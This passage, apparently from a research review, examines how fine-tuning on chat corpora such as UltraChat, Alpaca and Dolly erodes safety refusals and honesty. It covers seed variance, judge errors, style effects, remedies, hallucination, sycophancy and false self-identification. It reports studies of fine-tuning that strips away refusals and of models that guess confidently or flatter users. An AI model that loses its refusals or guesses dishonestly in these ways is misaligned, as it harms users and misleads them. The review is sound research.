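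Nearly all the other evidence comes from single-turn datasets, mainly Alpaca and Dolly, in which each conversation is one request and one answer. No published study seems to have tested whether fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations makes an aligned model more likely to comply with harmful requests late in a conversation, which is where one might expect UltraChat's effects to differ from Alpaca's.

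### How much the scores vary by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how far a single result of this kind can be trusted. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained for five epochs and repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. They then tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

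Both datasets substantially increased the share of requests that each model fulfilled, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests between models trained with the same data and settings.

Part of that spread comes from randomness in how the models generate answers. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks more randomly. The 73% and 82% come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, so they reflect chance in both training and answering. In one case, a model given the same request for abuse aimed at foreign students twice told the user to be ashamed the first time and wrote the abuse the second time. The Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at 0.7 than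 at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model could have found the reverse. Temperature had no visible effect on the Mistral models.

A standard error calculated from the number of test requests leaves out the variation between training runs. If one model is trained on each of two corpora and the models' scores differ by five points, different random seeds could easily have caused the difference. Many comparisons in this field use single training runs.

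Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the paper's links lead to the base versions, so it is unclear which they used. If they used the base versions, the experiment shows the loss of the patchy refusals that base models already have, not the loss of deliberate safety training. LLaMA 7B seems to have lost such refusals in the same way when it was trained on Alpaca. The results on seeds and temperature are informative either way.

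To find out whether the new content or the training process was responsible, the group had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. The model lost far less safety than it had with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer after one epoch than before training, but slightly less safe by the end. So the damage seems to come mostly from answers that differ from what the model would have written. This might help explain why UltraChat has a small effect on newer chat models, whose own answers are probably more like ChatGPT's than like the terse human-written answers in Dolly. This is a guess that nobody appears to have tested.

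### Fewer refusals, but how much more harm?

Fraser and colleagues asked one of their Llama models for insults to use on a relative with different politics, and it produced a vague prediction that the economy would be a disaster. The automatic judge scored this as fulfilling the request, although the reply is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The invented figures below sort 100 responses to harmful requests into four groups, for an aligned model and for two models fine-tuned from it.

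| Response | Aligned model | After a chat corpus | After multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Safe answer | 10 | 31 | 10 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| **Refusal rate** | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| **Harmful response rate** | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| **Harmful, if the judge wrongly flags half of the incoherent responses** | 10% | 13% | 45% |

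Fine-tuning on the chat corpus cuts the refusal rate by 25 points, but most of the lost refusals become safe answers, such as general information or advice to seek help. The model trained on multiple-choice questions has the lowest harmful response rate of the three, but only because it can no longer write a sentence. If the judge mistakes its gibberish for harmful answers, it appears to be the most dangerous model.

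Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found both problems in practice. They fine-tuned four aligned models with LoRA and gave them 1,840 harmful requests from several collections. They used one judge to check whether the model had complied and another, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to check whether the response was harmful. After training on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some of the compliant answers must have been safe. For Llama 1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Compliance rose overall between the first epoch and the fifth while harmfulness fell, so a researcher using only one judge would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other measure.

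The group also trained the models on four tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how often Llama Guard classified responses as harmful, for the most accurate version of each model.

| Model | Before | School maths (GSM8K) | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science (ARC) | True-or-false reading (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
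| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The figures of 48.7% and 35.8% are probably mostly labelling errors. ARC's answers are single letters, and the Qwen models trained on it often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. Incoherence made the models look worse here, but a stricter judge would make the same models look safe, and neither result would be much use to a developer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of responses as well as their safety.

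Apart from those two cases, most of the models lost little safety, and Qwen3 4B became much safer on three of the four tasks. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell again, and the group could not explain why. Studies that stop after one epoch may therefore test models when they are near their most harmful. The results also depended on the safety test used. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a selection of requests from BeaverTails.

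### Lists, poems and other styles

Some harmless data damages safety more than others, and style seems to be part of the reason. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) stripped 1,000 Alpaca instructions to their core content and rewrote them as requests for a list or for a poem. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that touched on safety. They fully fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on each set, then tested it on 2,134 harmful requests in the same styles.

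Every version of the training data raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The share rose most when the request matched the style of the training data, so a model trained on harmless poems became especially likely to write harmful ones. Overall, training on lists caused the largest increase, even for requests in other styles, and training on the original instructions, which mix styles, caused the smallest. Adding plain requests to the list or poem data removed much of the effect.

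UltraChat must contain many lists written by ChatGPT, which this evidence suggests could weaken a model's refusals, but the variety of requests in the corpus should protect them somewhat.

Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples in one style made harmful requests in that style succeed far more often. For Llama, the success rate rose by 28 percentage points for lists, 39 for poems and 57 for legal documents. Adding 50 safety examples rewritten to match the style brought all three rates slightly below their levels before fine-tuning. Safety examples in their original wording worked about as well for lists, but left the success rate 17 points higher than before fine-tuning for poems and 10 points higher for legal documents.

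On ordinary datasets, matching the style mattered less. Training on Dolly raised the success rate of harmful requests by 30 points for Qwen2.5 3B, 42 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Gemma 3 12B. Safety examples in an unmatched style cancelled all three increases, and matching the style lowered the rate by less than one further point. Without safety examples, training on Alpaca with answers by GPT-4o raised the rate by only 18 points for Qwen, 5 for Llama and 0 for Gemma, so a developer who tested only Gemma on this dataset would see no harm from benign fine-tuning.

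### Which refusals survive

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked whether the wording of a refusal affects how long it lasts. They suspected that stock refusals are fragile because the model learns one fixed string for thousands of different requests. In a preliminary test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps.

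For the main experiment, they trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful requests came with one of three kinds of reply: a stock refusal, the matching chat model's normal reply, or an explanation of why that particular request was harmful. They then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the harmful response rates on AdvBench before and after this second round, averaged over three seeds.

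| Base model | Stock refusals | Chat model's usual replies | Explanations specific to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49%, then 75% | 47%, then 64% | 29%, then 59% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 24%, then 87% | 18%, then 73% | 11%, then 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42%, then 80% | 38%, then 69% | 35%, then 61% |

The models trained on explanations ended up safest in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models retain such behaviour better, but much of the advantage was there before the second round. For Qwen, the harmful response rate rose by 30 points with explanations and by 26 with stock refusals. For both Qwen and Mistral, the rate rose least with the chat model's usual replies. Llama was the only model for which explanations clearly gave the smallest rise. The results therefore support the claim that explanations make a model safer more strongly than the claim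 that they make the safety last.

The rates are surprisingly high for models trained with 1,000 safety examples, given that Kim and Kim got 6% or less on AdvBench with only 256. Llama Guard gave similar figures, so the judge is probably not the reason, at least for Llama. The experiment's comparison between kinds of refusal is therefore safer to use than the rates.

Preference training did not make the refusals permanent either, and a near-perfect score before fine-tuning was evidently a poor predictor of the score afterwards. After DPO on safety data, Mistral's chat model gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the AdvBench requests. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless Alpaca-style examples, the figure rose to 75%. When the preferred responses in DPO were chosen to be natural and helpful as well as safe, the figure after fine-tuning was 71%.

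### Ways to limit the loss

The best-supported remedy is to include some safety examples in the new training data. Hsiung and colleagues added them at 3% when fine-tuning their safety-trained Llama 2 7B model. This lowered the harmful response rate from 32% to 22% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 30% to under 3% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. Xiao and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples in 10,000 (0.5%), though the developers of the models they used had trained them much more thoroughly for safety.

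Hsiung and colleagues found that safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the later data, while Xiao and colleagues recommend examples that match it. Both could be right, because Hsiung and colleagues studied safety examples from an earlier stage of training, which later data can overwrite, while Xiao and colleagues studied examples mixed into the later data itself. The effect Hsiung and colleagues found is also fairly small. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmful response rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 40% for the least similar examples and 45% for the most similar. The random seed alone could produce a gap of that size, although the same pattern appeared in most of their comparisons.

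A lower learning rate is the easiest safeguard to try. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model trained at a rate of 0.00001 learned a sentiment-classification task well without greatly increasing its harmful answers. Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent effect on safety between 0.00002 and 0.001, but most of the models that crashed, and so dropped out of the comparison, had high rates. A low rate does not guarantee safety. Xiao and colleagues used 0.000005, half the survey's figure, and fine-tuning on Dolly still raised the success rate of harmful requests by 30 points or more.

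Other methods restrict which changes the training can make. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and uses techniques that help models learn new tasks without losing old ones. SafeLoRA compares the weights of an aligned model with those of its base model, treats the difference as the direction of safety, and moves the fine-tuned weights back toward it. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, SafeLoRA usually made the Llama models safer but less accurate. On the science task, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama 1B gave harmful responses 6.0% of the time instead of 10.8%, and its accuracy was 46% instead of 55%. For Qwen3 8B on the same task, every SafeLoRA version was less accurate and less safe than the model with ordinary LoRA.

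## Experiments on honesty

Fine-tuning on a chat corpus can teach a student model to guess, even if every answer in the corpus is true. The teacher answers from its own knowledge, and a student that knows less learns to answer the same questions in the same tone. Whether "I don't know" is honest also depends on what the model giving that answer knows. Refusals of harmful requests don't have this problem, because a scam letter does the same harm whichever model writes it.

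### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gave an early version of the argument. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce an expert's demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Gao imagined a human expert who knows more than the model. The expert seldom needs to ask for missing information, so the model learns to ask just as seldom, although it has more gaps to fill. If $h$ is the missing information and $x$ is what the expert does next, the model has to match

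$$P(x) = \sum_{h} P(x \mid h)\, P(h)$$

without seeing $h$. This amounts to drawing a value of $h$ from its own expectations and then acting as if it had observed that value. Suppose a teacher remembers a minor poet's year of birth and writes "She was born in 1871." A student with only a vague idea of the period picks a plausible year and writes the same kind of sentence, and a reader can't tell the two apart.

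John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. The news site The Decoder reported his example of a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the base model already has this information, the example trains it to answer from information it has; otherwise, it trains the model to produce a title anyway. For this reason, Schulman expected small models trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, to hallucinate more.

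Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, excluding tasks such as summarising a text or writing a story. When the model doesn't know the answer, training may make it memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg added that a model trained to copy OpenAI's models may also learn to abstain from questions that it can answer but they could not.

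Suppose a teacher model answers 80 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 20. The student model can reliably answer 50 of those 80. If it copies the teacher and answers all 80, 30 of its answers (37.5%) are confident guesses. If 6 of the guesses happen to be right, only 24 answers are false, but all 30 are dishonest because the student had no grounds for them.

Suppose the student can't correctly answer any of the 20 questions that the teacher declined to answer. Then there are 50 questions it can't answer correctly, and the teacher answered 30 of them. Even if the student could detect its own gaps perfectly, it would learn from this data to answer 60% of the time when it doesn't have the answer. To learn to abstain, it needs examples in which "I don't know" is the response to questions it can't answer correctly.

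The calculation also assumes that the student doesn't learn the missing facts in training. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights could add facts, just as pretraining does. That would help only with questions the corpus covers. The problem would also shrink if the teacher knew little more than the student, or if someone edited the answers to fit what the student knows. The problem may be worse with UltraChat than in the example, because ChatGPT wrote most of the questions and probably answered nearly all of them. If it answered 98 questions and the student knew the answers to 50, almost half of the student's answers would be guesses.

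Another reader pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models that had only SFT hallucinated less than both the base models and the models with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI measured this on tasks that supply a text, such as summarising, where a hallucination is anything in the output that isn't in the text. Goldberg's argument excludes such tasks, so the results don't refute it. The fall in Natural Questions scores after training on ChatGPT's output doesn't confirm the argument either, since it may reflect phrasing.

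### Training on facts the base model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training answers contain facts the model has not already learned. They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

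They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and continued others for 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned every training answer. The table shows accuracy on new questions, overall and for facts that the base model had reliably known.

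| Facts in the training set | All questions, early stop | Reliably known facts, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Reliably known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Known in some prompts | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 98.0% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model gave wrong answers for nearly half of the facts it had reliably known. Most of the damage came late, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. Even after 50 epochs, training on the natural mix, in which 36% of the facts were unknown, lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Developers seldom train on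 a chat corpus for close to 50 epochs, so a single pass through UltraChat probably does much less harm of this kind, unless the corpus repeats the same unfamiliar facts many times.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear equation to the results from all their training runs:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should cause a drop of about 4.2 points. The measured drop between the early stop and 50 epochs was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

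Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from the training data, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller (−3.0 instead of −8.3). Gekhman and colleagues, who tested only one model, took this as a sign that it had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, but came to doubt that explanation. When half of the training facts were new to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the model already knew all the training facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

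To find the cause, the group invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. This is evidence against learning to answer without knowledge as the cause, since that should have done similar damage with both kinds. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily with the invented names' resemblance to real ones, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for full names.

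Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\ k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The vectors $k$ are the model's internal representations of the new and old subjects, $u_y$ and $u_a$ represent the answer being scored and the new answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average over the answers the model currently predicts, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor is large when the model represents the two subjects similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece too, while learning about a code has little effect on where it places Milan, because the model represents the code and Milan differently.

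This is good evidence about why models forget, but weaker evidence against the guessing argument, which concerns questions the student could never answer. A model could also learn to answer freely about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for ordinary place names. A more direct test would be to ask the model about real places it had never learned about and check whether it abstains.

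The same group also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a real instruction dataset, using 15,000 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training, peaked at 86.9% across the runs, and ended at 79.5% with ordinary SFT, a net loss of only about 2.5 points. A variant called self-distillation penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy saved early in training. With this variant, accuracy ended at 85.2%, and the model did slightly better on AlpacaEval than with ordinary SFT.

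### What a model does when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at questions a model can't answer. Their idea is that the model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar training example, but it can still lower its loss by learning what responses to such examples are usually like. The best it can do is to use one set of probabilities $P^{*}$ for all of them, whatever the question:

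$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the training response in example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. In SFT, $P^{*}$ is the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples. In the invented example above, it would be 60% confident answers and 40% "I don't know".

One experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to fine-tune two copies of Llama 2 7B. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly from A to D. In the second's, the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as answers. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

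The group trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the base model had done badly on, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but these weren't matched to the questions the base model had done badly on. It abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't.

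The third model is the most relevant to chat corpora. ChatGPT's admissions of ignorance correspond to gaps in its own knowledge, so they may be partly random relative to what the student knows. Adding more of them to the corpus might therefore make the student abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the remedy used in Kang and colleagues' second model. In a training set where half of the facts were unknown, they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". At the early stop, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all questions, correct answers fell from the ordinary model's 43.0% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%, which is a good trade-off for most purposes.

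### Training that rewards abstention

The relabelling method needs a list of what each student doesn't know. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's own answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with ordinary SFT, using chat models that could already abstain. They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a factual question set, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, answering without access to documents.

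| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions count as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions score zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

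Ordinary SFT eliminated abstention, and the same happened with Qwen2.5 7B, whose chat version had abstained on 15.9% of questions. The guessing argument predicts this for a training set in which every question gets an answer. The SFT model also gave fewer correct answers than before. Guessing can't explain that, because answering instead of abstaining can only add correct answers, so the training evidently did other damage too. Unlike this training set, a chat corpus contains some "cannot" replies, so it might leave more abstention intact.

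The two reinforcement learning runs differ only in how they score an abstention. The algorithm samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. If one response is "I don't know" and the other is wrong, a binary reward gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the difference. In TruthRL, a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The abstention is then above the group's average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns

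$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, so it pays to answer only if $p$ is above one half.

On CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, even with retrieved documents, the SFT model was wrong nearly every time. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of them and was wrong on the other 15.5%. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of +0.5 for abstaining, which made the model abstain too much, and −0.5, which made it hallucinate more.

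Kang and colleagues used harsher penalties, with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so answering had a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 60%. For longer texts, they trained a separate model to predict the reward and to give low scores to claims it couldn't check. After ordinary SFT, 47% of the facts in generated biographies and 45% of those in film and book plots were true. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised these figures to 64% and 80%. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy, while the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

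Supervised abstention can work well on the kind of question used in training. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, measured abstention with an F1 score, which falls when a model abstains needlessly or answers questions it should have declined. On such questions, the supervised method scored 79.6 for Llama 3 8B, and their own reinforcement learning method scored 67.1. But the supervised model answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.8% before training and 59.4% for the reinforcement learning model, and it lost far more accuracy on other question sets.

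### Editing a chat corpus to fit the student

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a chat corpus, unlike the experiments above. The data consists of 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant, with human-written answers. Training starts from the base model Qwen3 4B, and the main method, Recall Rewrite, adapts each answer to what that model knows.

The method splits an answer into separate claims. For each claim that depends on knowledge, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each of them twice. The method keeps the claim if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. The other model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with an "I don't know" response if too little is left. The method kept about 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims.

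The group asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published counts and percentages, then rounded.

| Training of Qwen3 4B | Abstentions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
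| Tülu 3's much larger SFT mixture | 1 | 2,689 | 5,100 | 34.4% |
| OpenAssistant, claims the base model finds unlikely removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| OpenAssistant, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Developer's own chat version | 243 | 6,100 | 4,000 | 60.5% |

This is the closest available test of the guessing argument on ordinary assistant data, and the results support it. After normal SFT, the model wrote a biography of almost everyone it was asked about, and nearly two-thirds of its claims were unsupported. Training on a much larger and newer data mixture didn't help. Removing the unlikely claims from the training answers cut the number of unsupported claims by about a third and barely changed the number of supported ones, but the model still hardly ever abstained.

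Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by more than three-quarters but also halved the supported ones. Becker and colleagues report another score that rises from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts every abstention as a fully accurate biography. Without the abstentions, it rises from about 34 to 52. Most of the abstentions were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. In a second test, on subjects from finance to geography, the model sometimes also abstained on well-known ones.

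Training the base model on its own answers instead did not help, with 34.0% of its claims supported. Those answers contain the model's mistakes, which the training reinforces. The developer's chat version abstained about as often as the Recall Rewrite model but made more than twice as many supported claims, so there is clearly room for better methods. Nobody appears to have tried Recall Rewrite on UltraChat. The result might be similar, because the method depends on the gap between the answers and the student's knowledge, whoever wrote the answers.

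### Stated confidence

A model can give an answer and still be honest about its doubts, for example by writing that a date is probably right. Its stated confidence is calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are true. Imitation could harm calibration as it harms abstention, because the student learns the teacher's confident wording, such as "certainly", along with the fact.

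The evidence on how chat datasets affect honesty is indirect. Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA models on ChatGPT's output, and the models learned its authoritative tone but did not gain its knowledge. This suggests that the models were overconfident, but the group did not compare the tone of each answer with its accuracy.

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, came closer to doing so, though with models fine-tuned on scientific material. They asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts. A program rated how certain the wording sounded on a scale of 1 to 6. They measured internal confidence as the average log-probability each model gave its own tokens. Overall, the scientific models sounded more certain than general models but had lower internal confidence and made less accurate claims.

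The differences in wording were small. The 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 scored 4.77 for certainty and its scientific version scored 4.82. The internal measure changed more, falling from −0.166 to −0.228, or from about 85% to 80% average probability per token, but it rose for the 70-billion-parameter pair. This measure may also be weak evidence about honesty, because a model can give a token low probability when there are several good ways to word a true sentence.

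The more useful finding is that, across six models, how certain a paragraph sounded had almost no correlation with how accurate it was. If the same is true of models trained on UltraChat, readers can't judge those models' accuracy by their tone, but someone would have to test them to find out.

### Agreement with mistaken users

Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear, such as agreeing that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon because the user said so. Researchers can measure it by asking a model the same questions with and without the user's mistaken opinion and counting how many correct answers change. No published experiment appears to have done this before and after training on UltraChat alone.

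One concern is that UltraChat may contain few examples of polite disagreement, because ChatGPT played the users and probably wrote few confident mistakes for the assistant to correct. But if the teacher model does correct users, the student learns to do so too. Both Zephyr models rejected the premise of the helicopter question, though the test did not include a user who insisted that the premise was true.

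Schulman thought fine-tuning data should include replies that challenge a false premise or admit an error. He expected SFT to teach a model how to write such replies, and reinforcement learning to teach it when they are needed. But according to The Decoder, he also warned that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards whatever people find convincing. Preference training could therefore make a model more sycophantic, so if Zephyr were sycophantic after DPO, that would be weak evidence that UltraChat was the cause.

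### Claims about the model itself

A student model that learns from ChatGPT to say that OpenAI trained it makes a false claim about itself, even though the statement was true when ChatGPT made it. The same applies to statements about its training cutoff or whether it can look things up online. "I am an AI language model" remains true after copying, which may be why the problem is easy to overlook.

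There seems to be no published count of such statements in UltraChat, or of how often models fine-tuned on it repeat them. A text search for "OpenAI" would find most candidates in the dataset. Measuring the effect on the models needs more care, because newer base models may claim to come from OpenAI even before fine-tuning, due to chatbot text in their pretraining data. A fair test would therefore also test the base model before fine-tuning.

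A developer could fix this by removing or rewriting these replies. Rewriting is probably better, because removal has the same drawback as filtering out ChatGPT's disclaimers. The developer could replace the teacher model's name and dates with the student's own, which, unlike Recall Rewrite, would require almost no information about which facts the student has learned.

### Why TruthfulQA doesn't settle the question

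TruthfulQA is the most common measure of truthfulness for models trained on chat corpora, but its scores can favour a model that guesses. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. If the first abstains on the remaining 40 and the second guesses, the second would get about 10 more right by chance and score 70 instead of 60.

| Way of scoring | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
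|---|---|---|
| True answers, with abstentions counted as true | 100 | 70 |
| Answers that are both true and informative | 60 | 70 |
| Multiple choice, where both models have to guess | 70 | 70 |

The more honest model ranks first, second or equal depending on how answers are scored. Reporting only the share of answers that are both true and informative, as Wang and colleagues did in their main comparison, favors the model that guesses. The share of true answers, whether informative or not, rewards evasion instead.

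Another problem is that TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so a student model can do well by learning from ChatGPT's text to be sceptical of anything that sounds like a myth. The guessing argument concerns obscure facts, such as the details of a little-known person's life. These involve no popular mistake to avoid, so a model could do well on TruthfulQA and still invent most of a biography.

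A false answer on TruthfulQA also doesn't show whether the model lacked the correct information or contradicted information it had. To distinguish these cases, a test must first establish what the model treats as true, for instance by asking the same question in several neutral ways, and then check whether the answer changes when a user or an instruction pushes for a different one. No such test appears to include a model trained only on chat data.

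Sorting facts by how reliably the base model gets them right, as Gekhman and colleagues did, is the first half of such a test. If a fine-tuned model gets a fact wrong that its base model reliably got right, the error can't be because the base model lacked the fact. Fine-tuning may have erased the fact, or, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, the model may still store it but fail to retrieve it. The answers alone don't show which happened, so researchers have to look for signs of the fact inside the model.

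## Tests on tasks unlike the training conversations

UltraChat consists of English text conversations, mostly about harmless subjects. People may use the trained model quite differently, for example by writing to it in Tajik or connecting it to software that moves money. Transfer means that a behaviour learned on one kind of prompt also appears on another.

A behaviour learned from the training conversations can carry over to new tasks, as when a model that learned to decline harmful requests in its written replies also stops fetching web pages to fulfil them. It can fail to carry over, as when a model refuses in conversation to falsify a student's grade but does it once it has access to the school's records. It can also appear where it doesn't belong, as when Zephyr mentioned having no personal experiences in an answer about cleaning a car.

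To measure transfer, researchers need rates from before and after training, both for prompts that resemble the training conversations and for prompts that don't. Suppose training raises refusals of harmful chat requests from 20% to 80%, and refusals of harmful requests involving tools from 10% to 40%. The gain is 60 percentage points for chat and 30 for tools, so about half of the effect carried over. Tests of released models usually report only the final rates, which can't show how much the fine-tuning data contributed.

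### New kinds of harm

Safety datasets usually cover many kinds of harm at once, so a good score on a new set of requests is weak evidence that a model will refuse kinds of harm missing from its safety data. Kim and Kim's models complied with a much larger share of harmful requests from HarmBench than from AdvBench, but the HarmBench requests may simply be harder to recognise as harmful. A cleaner test would be to remove every fraud example from the safety data and then ask the model for a scam letter, but no published experiment seems to have done this with a chat corpus.

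There is better evidence that the opposite behaviour, compliance, spreads to new subjects. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen chat models, entirely in English, to comply with harmful requests. In the simplest version, the training data had no examples about subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which Qwen models normally avoid. The models still became less likely to refuse questions on those subjects, even in Chinese. The training data was purpose-built from harmful answers, and UltraChat probably contains very few of those, so the result shows that fine-tuning can have this effect but doesn't predict that UltraChat will.

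### Other languages

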